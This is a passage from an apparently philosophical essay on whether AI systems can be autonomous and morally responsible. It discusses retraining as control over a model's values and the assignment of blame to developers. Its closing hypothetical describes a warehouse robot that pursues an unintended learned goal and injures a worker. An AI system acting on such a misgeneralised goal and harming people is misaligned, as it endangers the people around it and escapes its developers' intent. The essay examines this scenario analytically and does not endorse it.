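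Developers can also retrain a model easily. That possibility alone doesn't make a decision less the model's own, just as a person's decision is still hers if a surgeon could have altered her brain but didn't. It matters more if developers watch what a model does and keep retraining it until it behaves as they want. They are then in much the same position as the goddess, who would have adjusted her plan to overcome any obstacle.

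People aren't completely protected from such control. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* considers what happens if someone hijacks a patient's brain implant. But people usually change one another's values by giving reasons, which the other person can reject. Retraining changes a model's weights whether or not the model would accept the reasons for the change. This difference matters on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account, which holds that a responsible person acts from her own mechanism for responding to reasons. Even if a model responded to reasons very well, it would be hard to say what makes the mechanism its own. Battaglia (2026) applies Fischer and Ravizza's account to military AI in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*.

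### Explaining a decision and assigning responsibility

Neuroscience News reports that Martela thinks greater autonomy may shift moral responsibility from developers to the AI itself. This doesn't follow from the claim that an AI system is the source of its decisions. If a dog bites a postman, the dog decided to bite, but the owner who left the gate open is to blame.

List similarly distinguishes free will, which he uses to explain behaviour, from responsibility, a moral status that also requires the ability to make moral judgements. Great apes probably have free will in his sense but largely lack that ability. Bryson defines moral agents as those whom a society holds responsible, so the status depends partly on social practice. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* notes that experimental evidence could bear on whether ordinary adults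 have the control that responsibility requires. Such evidence should also bear on whether machines have it.

Verschure worries that blaming a machine could hide the responsibility of the people who built or deployed it. According to Science X, he compares the problem to war crimes, where a court has to consider both the soldier and the chain of command. The comparison is a good one because a soldier's guilt doesn't reduce the guilt of the officer who gave the order. If machines ever became responsible for what they do, their developers could still be fully responsible too.

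Suppose a warehouse robot learns to head for the end of an aisle instead of the parcel it should collect, and injures a worker on the way. Researchers might show that the learned goal caused the collision and that no engineer had intended that goal. To decide who is responsible for the injury, a court would still need to know whether the company should have tested the robot with parcels in other places, and who could have stopped the robot.
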